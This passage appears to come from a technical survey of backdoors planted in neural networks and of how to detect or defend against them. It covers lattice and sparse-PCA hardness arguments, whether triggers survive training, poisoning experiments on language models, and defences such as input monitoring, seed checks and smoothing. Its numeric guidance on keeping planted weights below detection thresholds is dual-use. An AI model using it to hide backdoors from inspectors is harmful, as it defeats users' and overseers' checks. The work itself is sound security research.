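With a single row, the task is to split n random numbers into two groups with almost equal totals, a problem called number balancing. Some split has a difference of about 2^−n. Karmarkar and Karp's method from 1982 repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which commits them to opposite groups. It reaches a difference of about 2^(−c·log² n) for some constant c, and no known polynomial-time algorithm does better. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that, if the best known lattice algorithms are close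 to optimal, polynomial-time algorithms cannot reach 2^(−log^(3+ε) n) for any fixed ε above 0. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can improve on Karmarkar and Karp's method in the range between these two bounds.

When A has many rows, one sign vector has to balance all of them at once, which is the symmetric binary perceptron problem. A simple algorithm goes through the columns of A one at a time and adds or subtracts each, whichever keeps the running total shorter. In the example, Az has a length of about 1,000 for a random sign vector, about 63 for the one this algorithm finds, and at most 2 × 10^−27 for the planter's. The best known polynomial-time algorithms improve on the simple one by at most a constant factor, leaving sums of about √m in size.

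The argument that nobody can do much better uses the original version of CLWE, with the columns of A as the vectors. Each column is paired with a number. These numbers are either all random or all noisy inner products of the columns with the same secret vector, modulo 1. Suppose an algorithm could find a vector x of small whole numbers, not all zero, with Ax very close to zero. We could then multiply each column's number by the matching entry of x and add the results modulo 1. If the numbers come from a secret, the total is the secret's inner product with Ax plus some noise, so it is close to a whole number. If they are random, the total is uniform. The algorithm would therefore let us solve CLWE.

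This argument rules out polynomial-time algorithms that bring every sum below m^−ε, for any fixed ε > 0. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan also give a direct reduction from lattice problems, which needs a weaker assumption than the route through CLWE.

For large m, known algorithms reach sums of about √m, and the lattice argument rules out only sums below m^−ε, which leaves a gap. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) close most of this gap for algorithms that process one column at a time, cannot revise earlier choices, and produce solutions of predictable length. They prove that such algorithms cannot beat the known ones by more than a logarithmic factor.

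### Backdoor strength

For a network M with secret z, the backdoor strength that Bogdanov and colleagues define is

(smallest distance between M(x) and M(x′) that an efficient attacker can achieve) / (largest distance between M(x) and M(x + z))

The attacker reads all the weights and chooses both inputs, while the planter has to succeed on every input x. Her secret is worth something only if the ratio is above 1. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

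(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / √(nm)

up to a constant and a factor of m^ε. In the example, 2^100/1,000 is about 10^27 before the later layers' distortion, α/β.

Distortion can greatly reduce this guaranteed strength. The paper uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with 0. At the common default slope of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guarantee by a factor of 100. A ten-layer network would still have a guaranteed strength of about 10^7 if its nine later weight matrices preserved distances exactly, but only about 1 if each of those matrices could stretch some directions six times as much as others.

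The proof that an outsider cannot make the sums small relies on the hardness of lattice problems in at most m dimensions, and existing programs can handle such problems in 100 dimensions. An outsider might therefore do better than the theorem suggests, although he would have to do vastly better to match the planter. The theorem also assumes very precise arithmetic. In the example, rounding the weights to standard 32-bit numbers changes each row's sum by about 2.5 × 10^−6, which would reduce the strength before distortion to roughly 40,000 unless the planter corrected for it.

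The definition also applies to triggers that flip an answer, if one compares the lengths of the input changes instead of output distances. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the cosine construction of Goldwasser and colleagues has a strength below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If the secret is spread over 64 coordinates, the planter flips the answer by adding a vector of length 16, while an outsider can flip it within a few attempts by changing a single coordinate by 1. The strength is therefore at most about 1/16.

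Other random networks are also easy to fool without a secret. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the gradient attack on random two-layer networks to convolutional ones, which are common in image recognition. One gradient step again finds a change that flips the network's answer. The change is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input coordinates, and Daniely and Mehalel prove that this is essentially the shortest possible. Knowing a secret therefore helps little with flipping answers in such networks, but it can help much more with keeping outputs the same, which outsiders find hard.

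### What the secret does

The secret lets its holder find pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, but it does not let her choose a wrong answer for the network to give. If she adds z to a picture of a boot, the network gives nearly the same output as for the original picture, so she cannot use z to make the network label the boot a shirt.

Adding z changes each coordinate by only 1, which is invisible in an image with 256 grey levels. She can make the change visible by adding 50z, which makes the picture look covered in static. The change in output grows by a factor of at most about 50 before distortion, so it remains tiny. A network that ignores static may be doing what its user wants, so the trigger causes harm only if the altered input should produce a different output. For example, a system that compares outputs to check whether two files match would accept a copy that differs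 in every coordinate.

As with the ReLU trigger, using the secret z can reveal it, because anyone who sees the same input with and without z can find z by subtraction.

Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a benign use, in which a company reveals z to prove that it trained a network. The verifier runs the network on the all-zero input and on z, and checks that the outputs nearly agree. Revealing z works only once, but a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without disclosing the secret, would let the company repeat the demonstration.

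### Why "was it planted?" is the wrong question

A typical clean matrix already has about 10^30 suitable sign vectors, so even an unlimited search could not reveal which of them, if any, a planter had chosen. For the same reason, no one could truthfully certify that a clean network is free of such vectors.

The weights contain almost no information about whether anyone knows one of these vectors, which is what matters. No efficient algorithm is supposed to find one after the matrix has been chosen, so a person who produces one has almost certainly influenced that choice. The ownership proof relies on this inference.

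Computational hardness therefore plays a different role here than in the earlier constructions. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would let a detector find the periodic pattern in a planted cosine network. It would not make planting easier to detect in the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, but it could remove the advantage of knowing the secret, because outsiders might then find equally good vectors, even in networks that nobody had tampered with.

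### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the trigger on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network converts each 784-pixel picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures. The first layer is a fixed 256-by-784 matrix. During training, a penalty keeps the later matrices close to distance-preserving. The network doesn't classify the pictures, because reducing its output to ten categories would require another compressing layer, which the theorem does not allow.

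A linear classifier on the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. To leave room for a scaled-up z, the researchers made the pictures greyer after training, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot picture and its altered version are much closer together than those of two different ankle boots.

This shows that a useful network can meet the three conditions, but the layer compresses too little for the theorem to guarantee much. With n/m about 3, the formula for strength gives about 0.02 even before distortion. A test that adds up the squared weights would have an advantage of about 0.16. Clean matrices of this size have sign vectors that make every sum about ten times smaller than usual, but none that do much better. A planter who wants a closer match has to plant a vector that clean matrices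 lack, and an unlimited search could then detect it.

A second set of experiments did this deliberately. The researchers planted vectors in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, and made every sum smaller than about 10^−8. They then tried to find equally good vectors with three algorithms: choosing the shortest column, processing the columns one at a time, and rounding a random solution of Ax = 0. The planted vector beat the best of their results by a factor of 200 million to 400 million. But the chance that a clean matrix of these sizes has such a vector is below 10^−60, so the statistical guarantee doesn't apply.

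They also tried lattice-basis reduction on matrices with up to 50 columns and about a third as many rows. It found the planted vector only when the sums were extremely small. They expect rounding errors to defeat this attack on larger matrices, but an attacker could avoid them with exact arithmetic, which still takes only polynomial time.

The rows of a planted 30-by-100 matrix also passed a standard test for Gaussian entries. That test checks only the shape of each row's distribution, which hardly changes when one weighted sum is fixed. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that efficient tests may be unable to detect planting even when the sums are this small, but they leave the question open. A planter who relied on this would again need detection to be computationally hard, which nobody has proved for these matrices.

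## What must change for deep networks with trained weights

The hardness theorems for the ReLU, cosine and distance-preserving networks all concern a layer of random numbers that training does not change. But in an ordinary image classifier or language model, training changes every layer. A planter can choose the initial random weights before training or edit the finished network afterwards, and each choice makes a proof difficult in different ways.

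### Honest training adds strong directions of its own

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out what the first step does to the incoming weights of a two-layer network that starts with Gaussian weights. They let the numbers of inputs, neurons and training examples grow in fixed proportion. With learning rate η, almost the entire change to neuron i's incoming weights is

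η · c · aᵢ · u

where aᵢ is the neuron's outgoing weight, u is the average of the training inputs after multiplying each by its label, and c is a constant that depends on the activation function. All the neurons move along the same direction u, each by its own Gaussian multiple. This is the planted distribution of sparse PCA, with u in the role of the secret direction v. If the labels depend on only a few input coordinates and there are plenty of examples, u is even close to sparse.

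Ba and colleagues prove that the direction a gradient step adds to the weights becomes visible in the top singular value at the same threshold as a planted direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons, that threshold is a spike strength θ of 0.5. Since θ grows with the square of the learning rate, a step twice as long as the threshold requires gives θ = 2, while a careful planter would stay below about 0.3. A detector that tests trained weights against the standard Gaussian distribution would therefore flag honestly trained networks, and more strongly than planted ones.

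Larger gradient steps change the weights in more than one direction. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) shows that the number of separate spikes in the hidden layer's outputs depends on the step size, with two appearing when the learning rate is n^0.29, where n is the number of examples. According to *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024), the remaining weights also stop varying equally in all directions. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) treats that remaining change as extra noise that rescales the initial weights.

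Honest training can produce strong directions that have no use for the task, so a detector that treats such directions as planted could flag a clean network. The test might seem reasonable because *SETOL* (2025) describes the large eigenvalues of trained layers as carrying information that helps a network handle new data. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons on labels that depended on one known direction, then removed that direction from the first layer's weights. The top eigenvalue of what remained was about 63, while the initial weights had none above about 4. By the formula for planted spikes, an eigenvalue of 63 corresponds to a θ of about 61. The remaining strong directions carry no information about the labels, and in the simulations the network did better on new data when the researchers prevented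 training from creating them.

For deeper networks, *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) derives equations that predict when learned directions emerge from the random bulk. The learned directions depend on the initial random weights, whereas the standard theory of spiked matrices assumes that signal and noise are independent. The predictions match wide image classifiers trained on ten categories, where the bulk keeps its shape and a few eigenvalues leave it. In language models and classifiers with a thousand categories, Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshapes the whole bulk, so a clean network can no longer be described as random weights plus a few spikes.

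Proving that planted triggers are detectable in deep networks with trained weights would require finding a statistic and bounding its values over every honest training recipe. A hardness proof can cover just one recipe, but it needs an efficient way to turn instances of a hard problem into networks with the distribution that this recipe produces.

### Planting before training

If the planter changes only the initial weights, the second requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the clean and planted distributions come from running the same training program on clean and planted initial weights, respectively. Anyone who can tell the trained networks apart can then tell the initial weights apart by running the training program on them first. So training cannot expose a computationally hidden structure to a fast detector, as long as the program runs in polynomial time and does not use the secret. For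 example, if gradient descent amplified a hidden sparse direction until it became visible, gradient descent would be a fast algorithm for sparse PCA.

The same argument applies to statistical closeness, and both versions allow training to change every layer.

Training may destroy the trigger. How much the weights change depends on the learning rate. In the smaller of the two learning-rate scalings that Ba and colleagues study, one step changes a typical weight by about 1/√d of its size, where d is the number of inputs. Researchers call this the lazy regime because the weights barely change. In the larger scaling, the total change is comparable in size to the initial weights, and the network learns new features.

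The cosine network of Goldwasser and colleagues shows what this does to a trigger. Suppose that training changed the incoming weights as well as the output weights, in ways unrelated to the secret. The trigger reverses each cosine by shifting its angle, and with a secret spread over 64 coordinates, a random change of relative size δ in each weight alters that shift by about 16δ turns. On average, the trigger then achieves a fraction

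e^(−2π²(16δ)²)

of the intended reversal. With 4,096 inputs, the lazy regime has δ of about 0.016, which leaves 29%. With a million inputs, δ is 0.001 and the trigger keeps more than 99%. Once the weights change by 5% of their size, almost nothing remains.

Very wide networks in the lazy regime could therefore keep such a trigger, but they also learn less. In the setting of Ba and colleagues, a network trained with the small learning rate cannot predict better than the best linear function of its inputs, while one trained with the large learning rate can for some targets.

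The sign-vector trigger of Bogdanov and colleagues is more fragile because it needs weighted sums that cancel almost perfectly. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a random change of 1% in each weight would leave sums of about 1, so their first layer must stay frozen.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to protect a network's behaviour against further training. They can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a constant-factor increase in size, so that it computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves it unchanged. But an inspector could easily recognise such a network, because an ordinary network's gradient is not zero for every example and every loss. They leave open how far their white-box triggers can survive gradient descent.

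### Carrying a signal through many layers

In a deep network, later layers also have to carry the trigger's effect to the output. Training does not optimize them for this if the training data contain no triggered inputs. A planter who wants to choose the output therefore has to use the secret to coordinate several layers. The detector cannot reproduce a process that depends on the secret, so the argument that training cannot expose the trigger no longer applies.

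Coordination between layers can reveal a direction that is hard to find in one layer alone. Sparse PCA is hard only if the detector does not know how far each neuron's weights have moved along v. After an honest first step of gradient descent, the detector knows how far they have moved along u, because the amounts are proportional to the neurons' outgoing weights. Demir and Doğan also show, in an idealised setting, that the useful part of the first layer quickly aligns with the second layer.

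Suppose a planted direction had the same property. In the layer with 4,096 inputs, 16,384 neurons, k = 40 and θ = 0.3, a detector could multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and average the products over all neurons. The 40 hidden coordinates would stand out by about 11 standard deviations. If the outgoing weights had a correlation of 0.4 with the hidden multiples, the hidden coordinates would still average more than 4 standard deviations, about as high as the largest chance fluctuation among 4,096 clean coordinates. A hardness proof for a deep network therefore has to cover all the altered layers jointly.

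### Attention, normalisation and ordinary ReLU

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues already covers deep networks, but it requires the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and common components do not. An ordinary ReLU, for example, gives the same output for vectors that differ only in their negative entries.

Layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. If it directly follows the first layer, an input x and its double 2x give nearly the same output. Anyone can then find two distant inputs that collide, and the guaranteed backdoor strength falls to about 0.

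Language models use attention to combine information from different positions in a text by taking weighted averages of vectors. When one position receives nearly all the weight, changes at the other positions have almost no effect. The weights also depend on products of the vectors, so sensitivity to a small change can grow without limit as the vectors' magnitudes grow. Therefore, neither of the theorem's two distance bounds holds for all inputs.

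The later layers do not make planting any easier to detect, because the statistical guarantee concerns the first layer's weights and holds whatever follows them. But they do break the proof that an outsider cannot do as well as the planter. Restoring that proof would require showing that collisions in the later layers are also hard to find, or that they are useless.

Language models violate the first-layer condition too. They begin by replacing each token, a word or part of a word, with a learned vector, so the first matrix is neither Gaussian nor frozen. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends to other compressing matrices, but have not proved it. Writing a token as a list of zeros with a single 1 satisfies the requirement that inputs be small whole numbers, but adding a sign vector to that list does not give another token. The ReLU and cosine triggers also rely on adding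 a vector to the input, which someone who can only type text cannot do.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* avoids most restrictions on architecture and training, but only by assuming that honest developers also convert their networks into obfuscated circuits before release.

### A theorem for pre-trained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues start from an already trained network instead. Its encoder turns an image into a list of features, and its fully connected layers turn those features into an answer. Their planter leaves the encoder unchanged and edits the fully connected layers. In each of these layers, a column of the weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one neuron.

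A clean reference replaces the unknown distribution of trained weights. It consists of the original weights plus independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² on certain columns. The planted version has the same noise plus, in each of these columns, a random multiple of a secret sparse direction. The multiples have variance σ². Subtracting the original weights and dividing by τ gives exactly the sparse PCA problem, with θ = σ²/τ² and one sample per altered column. For a single layer, the reduction introduces no error, and it applies even to a detector that has access to the original weights.

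If the noise is small enough, the noised reference network gives the same answers as the original, so it has no planted trigger. Here, a detector is sound only if it gives the same verdict on any two networks that classify every input alike. A sound detector must therefore pass the reference, and if it cannot tell the reference from the planted network, it must usually pass the planted network too.

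The proof covers inputs on which the original network scores one answer clearly above the others. In the experiments, the original and noised networks agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images, so they compute nearly, but not exactly, the same function.

A repository, however, may be able to use a detector that is not sound in this sense, as long as it rarely flags the networks that honest people upload. Honest people do not usually add Gaussian noise to a finished classifier, and their training leaves regularities that such noise disturbs. With the usual classification loss, for example, each step of gradient descent changes the columns for the different classes by amounts that add up to zero. Many recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so gradually removes any initial sum of the columns. After long training the columns add up to nearly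 zero, and adding independent noise to each would move the sum away from zero. A detector that checked this sum could flag both the noised reference and the planted network without flagging the original. The theorem does not rule out such a detector, because it implies only that the noised reference and the planted network are hard to tell apart.

### Checking the theorem against its experiments

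Accuracy provides a simple test for planted networks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and ResNet-18 is a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. On CIFAR-10, the original and noised ResNet-18 networks both score 86.8%, while the planted ones average 78.3%. Choudhary and colleagues allow the detector to use the data distribution, so it can measure accuracy on labelled images. If accuracies across random seeds are normally distributed with the reported spreads, flagging every network that scores below 85% has an advantage of more than 0.9.

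The theorem implies that this advantage should tend to 0, so the experiments cannot be in the range where its guarantee is meaningful. A user who does not know the original network's accuracy can infer less from a score of 78%, because a poorly trained ResNet-18 without a hidden trigger could score the same. Accuracy is also a much weaker signal for the Vision Transformer, an attention-based classifier, because it drops only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

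The spike strengths explain the discrepancy. The next table compares θ in the experiments with the limit in the hardness assumption, k√(log d/m), and with the top eigenvalue's threshold, √(d/m). In both formulas, m is now the number of altered columns. The ranges for θ cover all three datasets in the experiments, and the ConvNet is a small convolutional network.

| Network | d | k | m | √(d/m) | k√(log d/m) | θ in the experiments |
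|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, first edited layer | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 10 | 15 | 4,096 to 16,384 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 7 | 17 | about 9,200 to 25,600 |
| Vision Transformer | 384 | 19 | 10 | 6 | 15 | about 6,400 to 12,500 |

For ResNet-18, θ is between 530 and 1,470 times the limit. In a typical column, the planted change is four to seven times as long as the noise that should hide it. A detector that knows the original weights can subtract them, divide by τ and add up the squares. The sum is about 5,120 for the noised reference, with a standard deviation of about 100, and at least 97,000 on average for the planted network. A user without the original weights cannot do this directly, but the proof is meant to cover detectors that can.

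The theorem requires θ to become small compared with the limit. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k does not grow systematically with d across their three architectures, and they call this compatible with the theorem's condition, but a ratio that stays in the hundreds does not satisfy it.

The assumption is also slightly too broad when k is √d, the rule given for the experiments. It then allows values of θ up to almost √(d log d/m), but the top eigenvalue already detects spikes above √(d/m). For large d, some allowed values of θ lie between these two bounds, and the assumption is false for them. Requiring θ to be well below k/√m would fix this.

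### What ten altered columns can hide

If the spike is weak, no test can find the secret direction from only ten altered columns, however long it runs. The calculation with two independent secrets that gave the statistical bound for sign vectors also works here, and for ResNet-18 with θ = 1 it shows that no test has an advantage above about 0.05. At the spike strengths used in the experiments, this bound gives no protection, because a test that adds up squares succeeds.

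There seems to be little room in between for a computational gap. The formula √(k log d/m) for exhaustive search applies only when m is larger than about k log d, which is 137 here. With fewer columns, so many sparse directions fit the noise by chance that the search needs a θ of roughly k log d/m, or 14. A test using the top eigenvalue needs a θ of only about 7. By these rough estimates, a fast test can detect any spike that any test can detect, so the hardness of sparse PCA does not help hide the spike. A gap would open only with more than about 37 altered columns.

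Making the network wider does not help in the last layer, because a ten-category classifier has ten output columns at any width. The known reductions from planted clique do not cover this case. The one by Brennan and Bresler that allows more coordinates than samples requires k to be well below √m, which is about 3 here, while the experiments use k = 22. For this layer, a direct proof of statistical closeness at small θ would be stronger and simpler than an argument based on sparse PCA.

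Two refinements in the experiments also depart from the distributions in the proof. Choudhary and colleagues match the random multiples to the classes partly by size, whereas the multiples in sparse PCA samples are independent of the order of the samples. They also use a direction that is sparse only in a coordinate system computed from the network. They argue that neither change helps a fast detector. But with the second change, the reduction works only if the direction remains random to someone who knows the coordinate system, and their only evidence for this is that different runs of their optimisation give different directions.

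### The dependence between edited layers

When the planter edits several layers, each edited layer has its own secret direction. A layer's direction depends on the random multiples in the layer before it, because those multiples determine which neurons pass on the signal.

Choudhary and colleagues handle this with a hybrid argument, a standard technique in cryptography. They consider a sequence of networks that starts with the noised reference and gains one planted layer at each step until it reaches the planted network. If no fast detector can tell adjacent networks apart, and the number of layers is fixed, no fast detector can tell the noised reference from the planted network.

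To compare two neighbours, the proof inserts sparse PCA samples into one layer and generates the earlier layers itself. In a real planted network, the earlier multiples determine the direction in that layer. But the direction in the samples is unknown, so the proof cannot generate earlier layers that match it. The simulated network therefore has a different joint distribution from the real one.

Their answer is that no fast algorithm can recover the direction from the earlier layers. But a detector doesn't have to recover the direction. It only has to test whether two layers fit together better than chance would allow, and the partly connected groups of Bresler and Jiang show that detection can be easy where recovery is believed to be hard. Going through the layers in reverse order does not solve the problem, because building the following layer in the proof would then require knowing the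 multiples in the samples.

This is a gap in the proof, and nobody has shown that it leads to an attack. One could close it by proving or assuming that two linked layers are jointly hard to distinguish from noise. A low-degree calculation for such a pair would be a good first check. The gap affects the ConvNet results, because that network has two edited layers, but not the ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer results, where only one layer is edited.

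The ConvNet also shows how hard it is to keep a signal both hidden and effective. Choudhary and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much of the trigger's signal passes through an edited hidden layer. The bound is positive only if σ times the neurons' activation rate (the share of inputs on which a neuron's output is not 0) exceeds τ. This means the spike strength θ must exceed about 1 divided by the square of that rate. On CIFAR-10, they conservatively estimate the rate at 0.011, so θ would have to exceed 8,000, but the hardness assumption requires θ to be well below 15. The bound is pessimistic, and a planter could choose more active neurons. Even with an activation rate of one half, though, θ would have to exceed 4, which leaves a narrow range between 4 and 10, the value at which the top eigenvalue reveals the spike.

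## What a defender can use besides the weights

The hardness results for planted networks concern a detector that receives only one finished network. A defender who runs the network also sees the inputs that people submit. Some defenders control how the training program draws its random numbers, or have their own labelled data. Each of these resources changes the detection problem, and some make it easy.

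### The triggered input

A triggered input makes a sparse spike in the weights much easier to detect, because the input points roughly along the secret direction. In the ReLU network with a million inputs, a million neurons and θ = 0.06, a trigger of length 4 raises the mean activation to 1.69. With clean weights, an input as long as the triggered one would have a mean activation of about 1.645, with a standard deviation of about 0.0024. The triggered input's mean activation is about 19 standard deviations higher, so the defender can flag the input without knowing the secret.

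A defender has less to measure in the cosine network. The trigger reverses the sign of every cosine, and because each neuron has a random phase, the reversed values have the same distribution as ordinary ones. A monitor that checks only this distribution would miss the trigger. The input may still look odd, since the trigger adds a vector of length 16 when the secret is spread over 64 coordinates.

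### Reusing an observed trigger

In the ReLU and cosine networks, anyone who has the same input with and without the trigger can find the secret by subtraction. For the cosine network, even an approximate copy of the original input is enough to reveal that a backdoor was planted. Suppose a bank has an applicant's earlier application, which differs from the new one without the trigger by a vector of length r. The bank subtracts the earlier application from the new one, computes each neuron's weighted sum on the difference, multiplies each sum by 2π, and averages the cosines of the results. In a clean network this average is close to 0. In a planted one it is about −e^(−2π²r²), or −0.04 at r = 0.4. With 16,384 neurons, that is nearly eight standard deviations from 0.

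A defender who knows the secret can also repair either network. They replace the part of each neuron's weights along the secret direction with a fresh Gaussian number, then refit the threshold or output weights. The planted weights are exactly Gaussian in all other directions, so the repaired network has the clean distribution.

With signature triggers, observers who have seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, because a signature for one message is not valid for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. But a defender who finds the signature checker inside the network can run it on every incoming input and reject those with valid signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a single trigger could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

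Some planters can influence only the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a planter who chooses a secret rule for which inputs count as triggered and installs it only through the labels of training examples. If training on these examples teaches a network the rule, running the same training program on other examples labelled by that rule teaches it to a second network. A defender with as many labelled examples as the planter used can therefore reconstruct the rule as well as the first network learned it. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the planter cannot install it this way.

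Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, planting and reconstruction both succeeded. When reconstruction amounted to solving a variant of learning with errors, neither did better than chance. The result assumes that the defender has representative examples correctly labelled as triggered or not, which the weights alone do not provide. It does not cover planters who tamper with random numbers or edit weights.

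### Control of the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to stop a planter from tampering with the random numbers used in training. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that she drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together using a protocol that stays fair as long as one server is honest. The trainer must also prove that she ran the agreed program on the agreed data, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

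A short seed gives much of this protection with little work if the random layer never changes during training. For example, a standard pseudorandom generator can expand a 128-bit seed into the 67 million weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons. The client can repeat the expansion and check that the result matches the layer's weights. If the planter drew her weights from a planted distribution, almost certainly no seed produces them. The client should choose the seed, because otherwise the planter could try many and keep one whose layer suits her.

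These checks work when the client buys only computing power. A trainer who also chooses the architecture, data and program could put a trigger in any of them. Someone who downloads a network and cannot repeat its training has no such check.

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a general theory of when a defender can recognise a triggered input. It defines a game over a fixed class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

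1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With probability 1/2, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. Otherwise, the defender receives f* and x*. The defender can read the function's full description and must decide which case it is.

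The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to an advantage of 0.8.

If the trigger were not random, defence could be impossible even for very simple functions, such as those that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could put f's 1 at x* and f*'s 1 at another random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no method could beat guessing.

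For a defender with unlimited time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works when ε is well below 1/VC.

It fails above that level when inputs are drawn uniformly from a largest such set and f labels each one by a coin flip. Changing one label to get f* affects only a fraction 1/VC of the inputs and produces another sequence of coin flips, so f* looks exactly like f.

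The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspicious function, learns a new function from these labels, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. There is at least a four-in-five chance that none of the random inputs falls where f and f* differ. In that case, the change does not affect the prediction, which is usually the original answer. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspicious function's answer. The failure rate is at most about 15 · VC · ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the defender succeeds at least about 98.5% of the time.

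A trigger that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to recognise in this game. But the guarantee is hard to achieve for real networks. A ReLU network with 100 million weights can have a VC dimension of at least about that size. The guarantee would then require ε to be about 10^−11, and each prediction would need about 20 billion labelled inputs. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

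The game also assumes that the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. If an attacker adds a long vector to an input, the result may fall outside that distribution, where a function learned from ordinary inputs is not guaranteed to give the right answer.

### Defending in polynomial time

A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate any function in it from labelled examples. The defence above works with any such learner, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable once ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial.

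The converse fails, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared random function. There, Christiano and colleagues construct a class in which any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but no f* in the class is close enough to f for the attacker to use, so the defender has nothing to detect. They conjecture that a similar example exists in the ordinary model if standard cryptography is secure.

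For decision trees, a defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf holding the answer. When inputs are uniformly random bits, the defender only needs to count the questions. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth t with probability 2^−t. If two trees disagree on x*, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, so the depths of these leaves must add up to at least log₂(1/ε).

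Suppose each tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−40, so the two depths add up to at least 40. A random input takes 20 or more questions with probability below 0.1%. The original tree therefore almost always answers x* in fewer than 20 questions, so the altered tree needs more than 20. A defender who flags every input that takes at least 20 questions is wrong less than 0.1% of the time for either tree. The defender needs only one run of the tree and no examples.

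### Circuits that hide a trigger even during use

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logic gates and can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Their proof assumes two cryptographic tools. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that compute the same function. A puncturable pseudorandom function uses a key K to compute a random-looking bit for each input. The owner of K can make a punctured key that works on every input except a chosen x*, where the correct bit still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

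The attacker's f is an obfuscated circuit that uses K to compute the pseudorandom bit. The altered f* contains the punctured key and a stored answer for x* that is the opposite of the correct bit.

The proof compares f and f* with an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key but stores the correct bit. This circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The intermediate circuit differs from f* only in the stored bit, and an algorithm that could tell which bit was correct would break the pseudorandom function. So even a defender who holds x* and the whole circuit can barely do better than guess whether it is f or f*.

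In this construction ε is 2^−n, where n is the number of input bits, while the VC dimension grows polynomially. A defender with unlimited time would therefore almost always win, so run-time detection has a statistical-computational gap too. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, though trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense.

### Smoothing away a trigger

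A defender can try to disable triggers without finding out whether there are any. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse random smoothing, which runs the network on several noisy copies of an input and averages the outputs. Each copy has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a change of length r in the input changes the smoothed output by at most

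e√2 · r/σ

which is about 3.8r/σ. This holds whatever the planter did to the network.

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. If the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing can add up to 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of inputs. To limit the effect of a trigger of length 4 to 0.5, the theorem requires σ to be about 31. With 4,096 inputs, the noise would then be about 2,000 times as long as a unit input. A standard argument improves the constant from 3.8 to 0.8, but the noise would still be about 400 times as long as the input.

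A planter who knows σ can also use a longer trigger, or protect a signature against noise with an error-correcting code. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out a simpler attack in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The planter makes the network give wrong answers throughout a neighbourhood of one chosen input. Nearly all noisy copies of that input then get wrong answers, while the network's overall accuracy hardly changes.

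### Correcting answers with random questions

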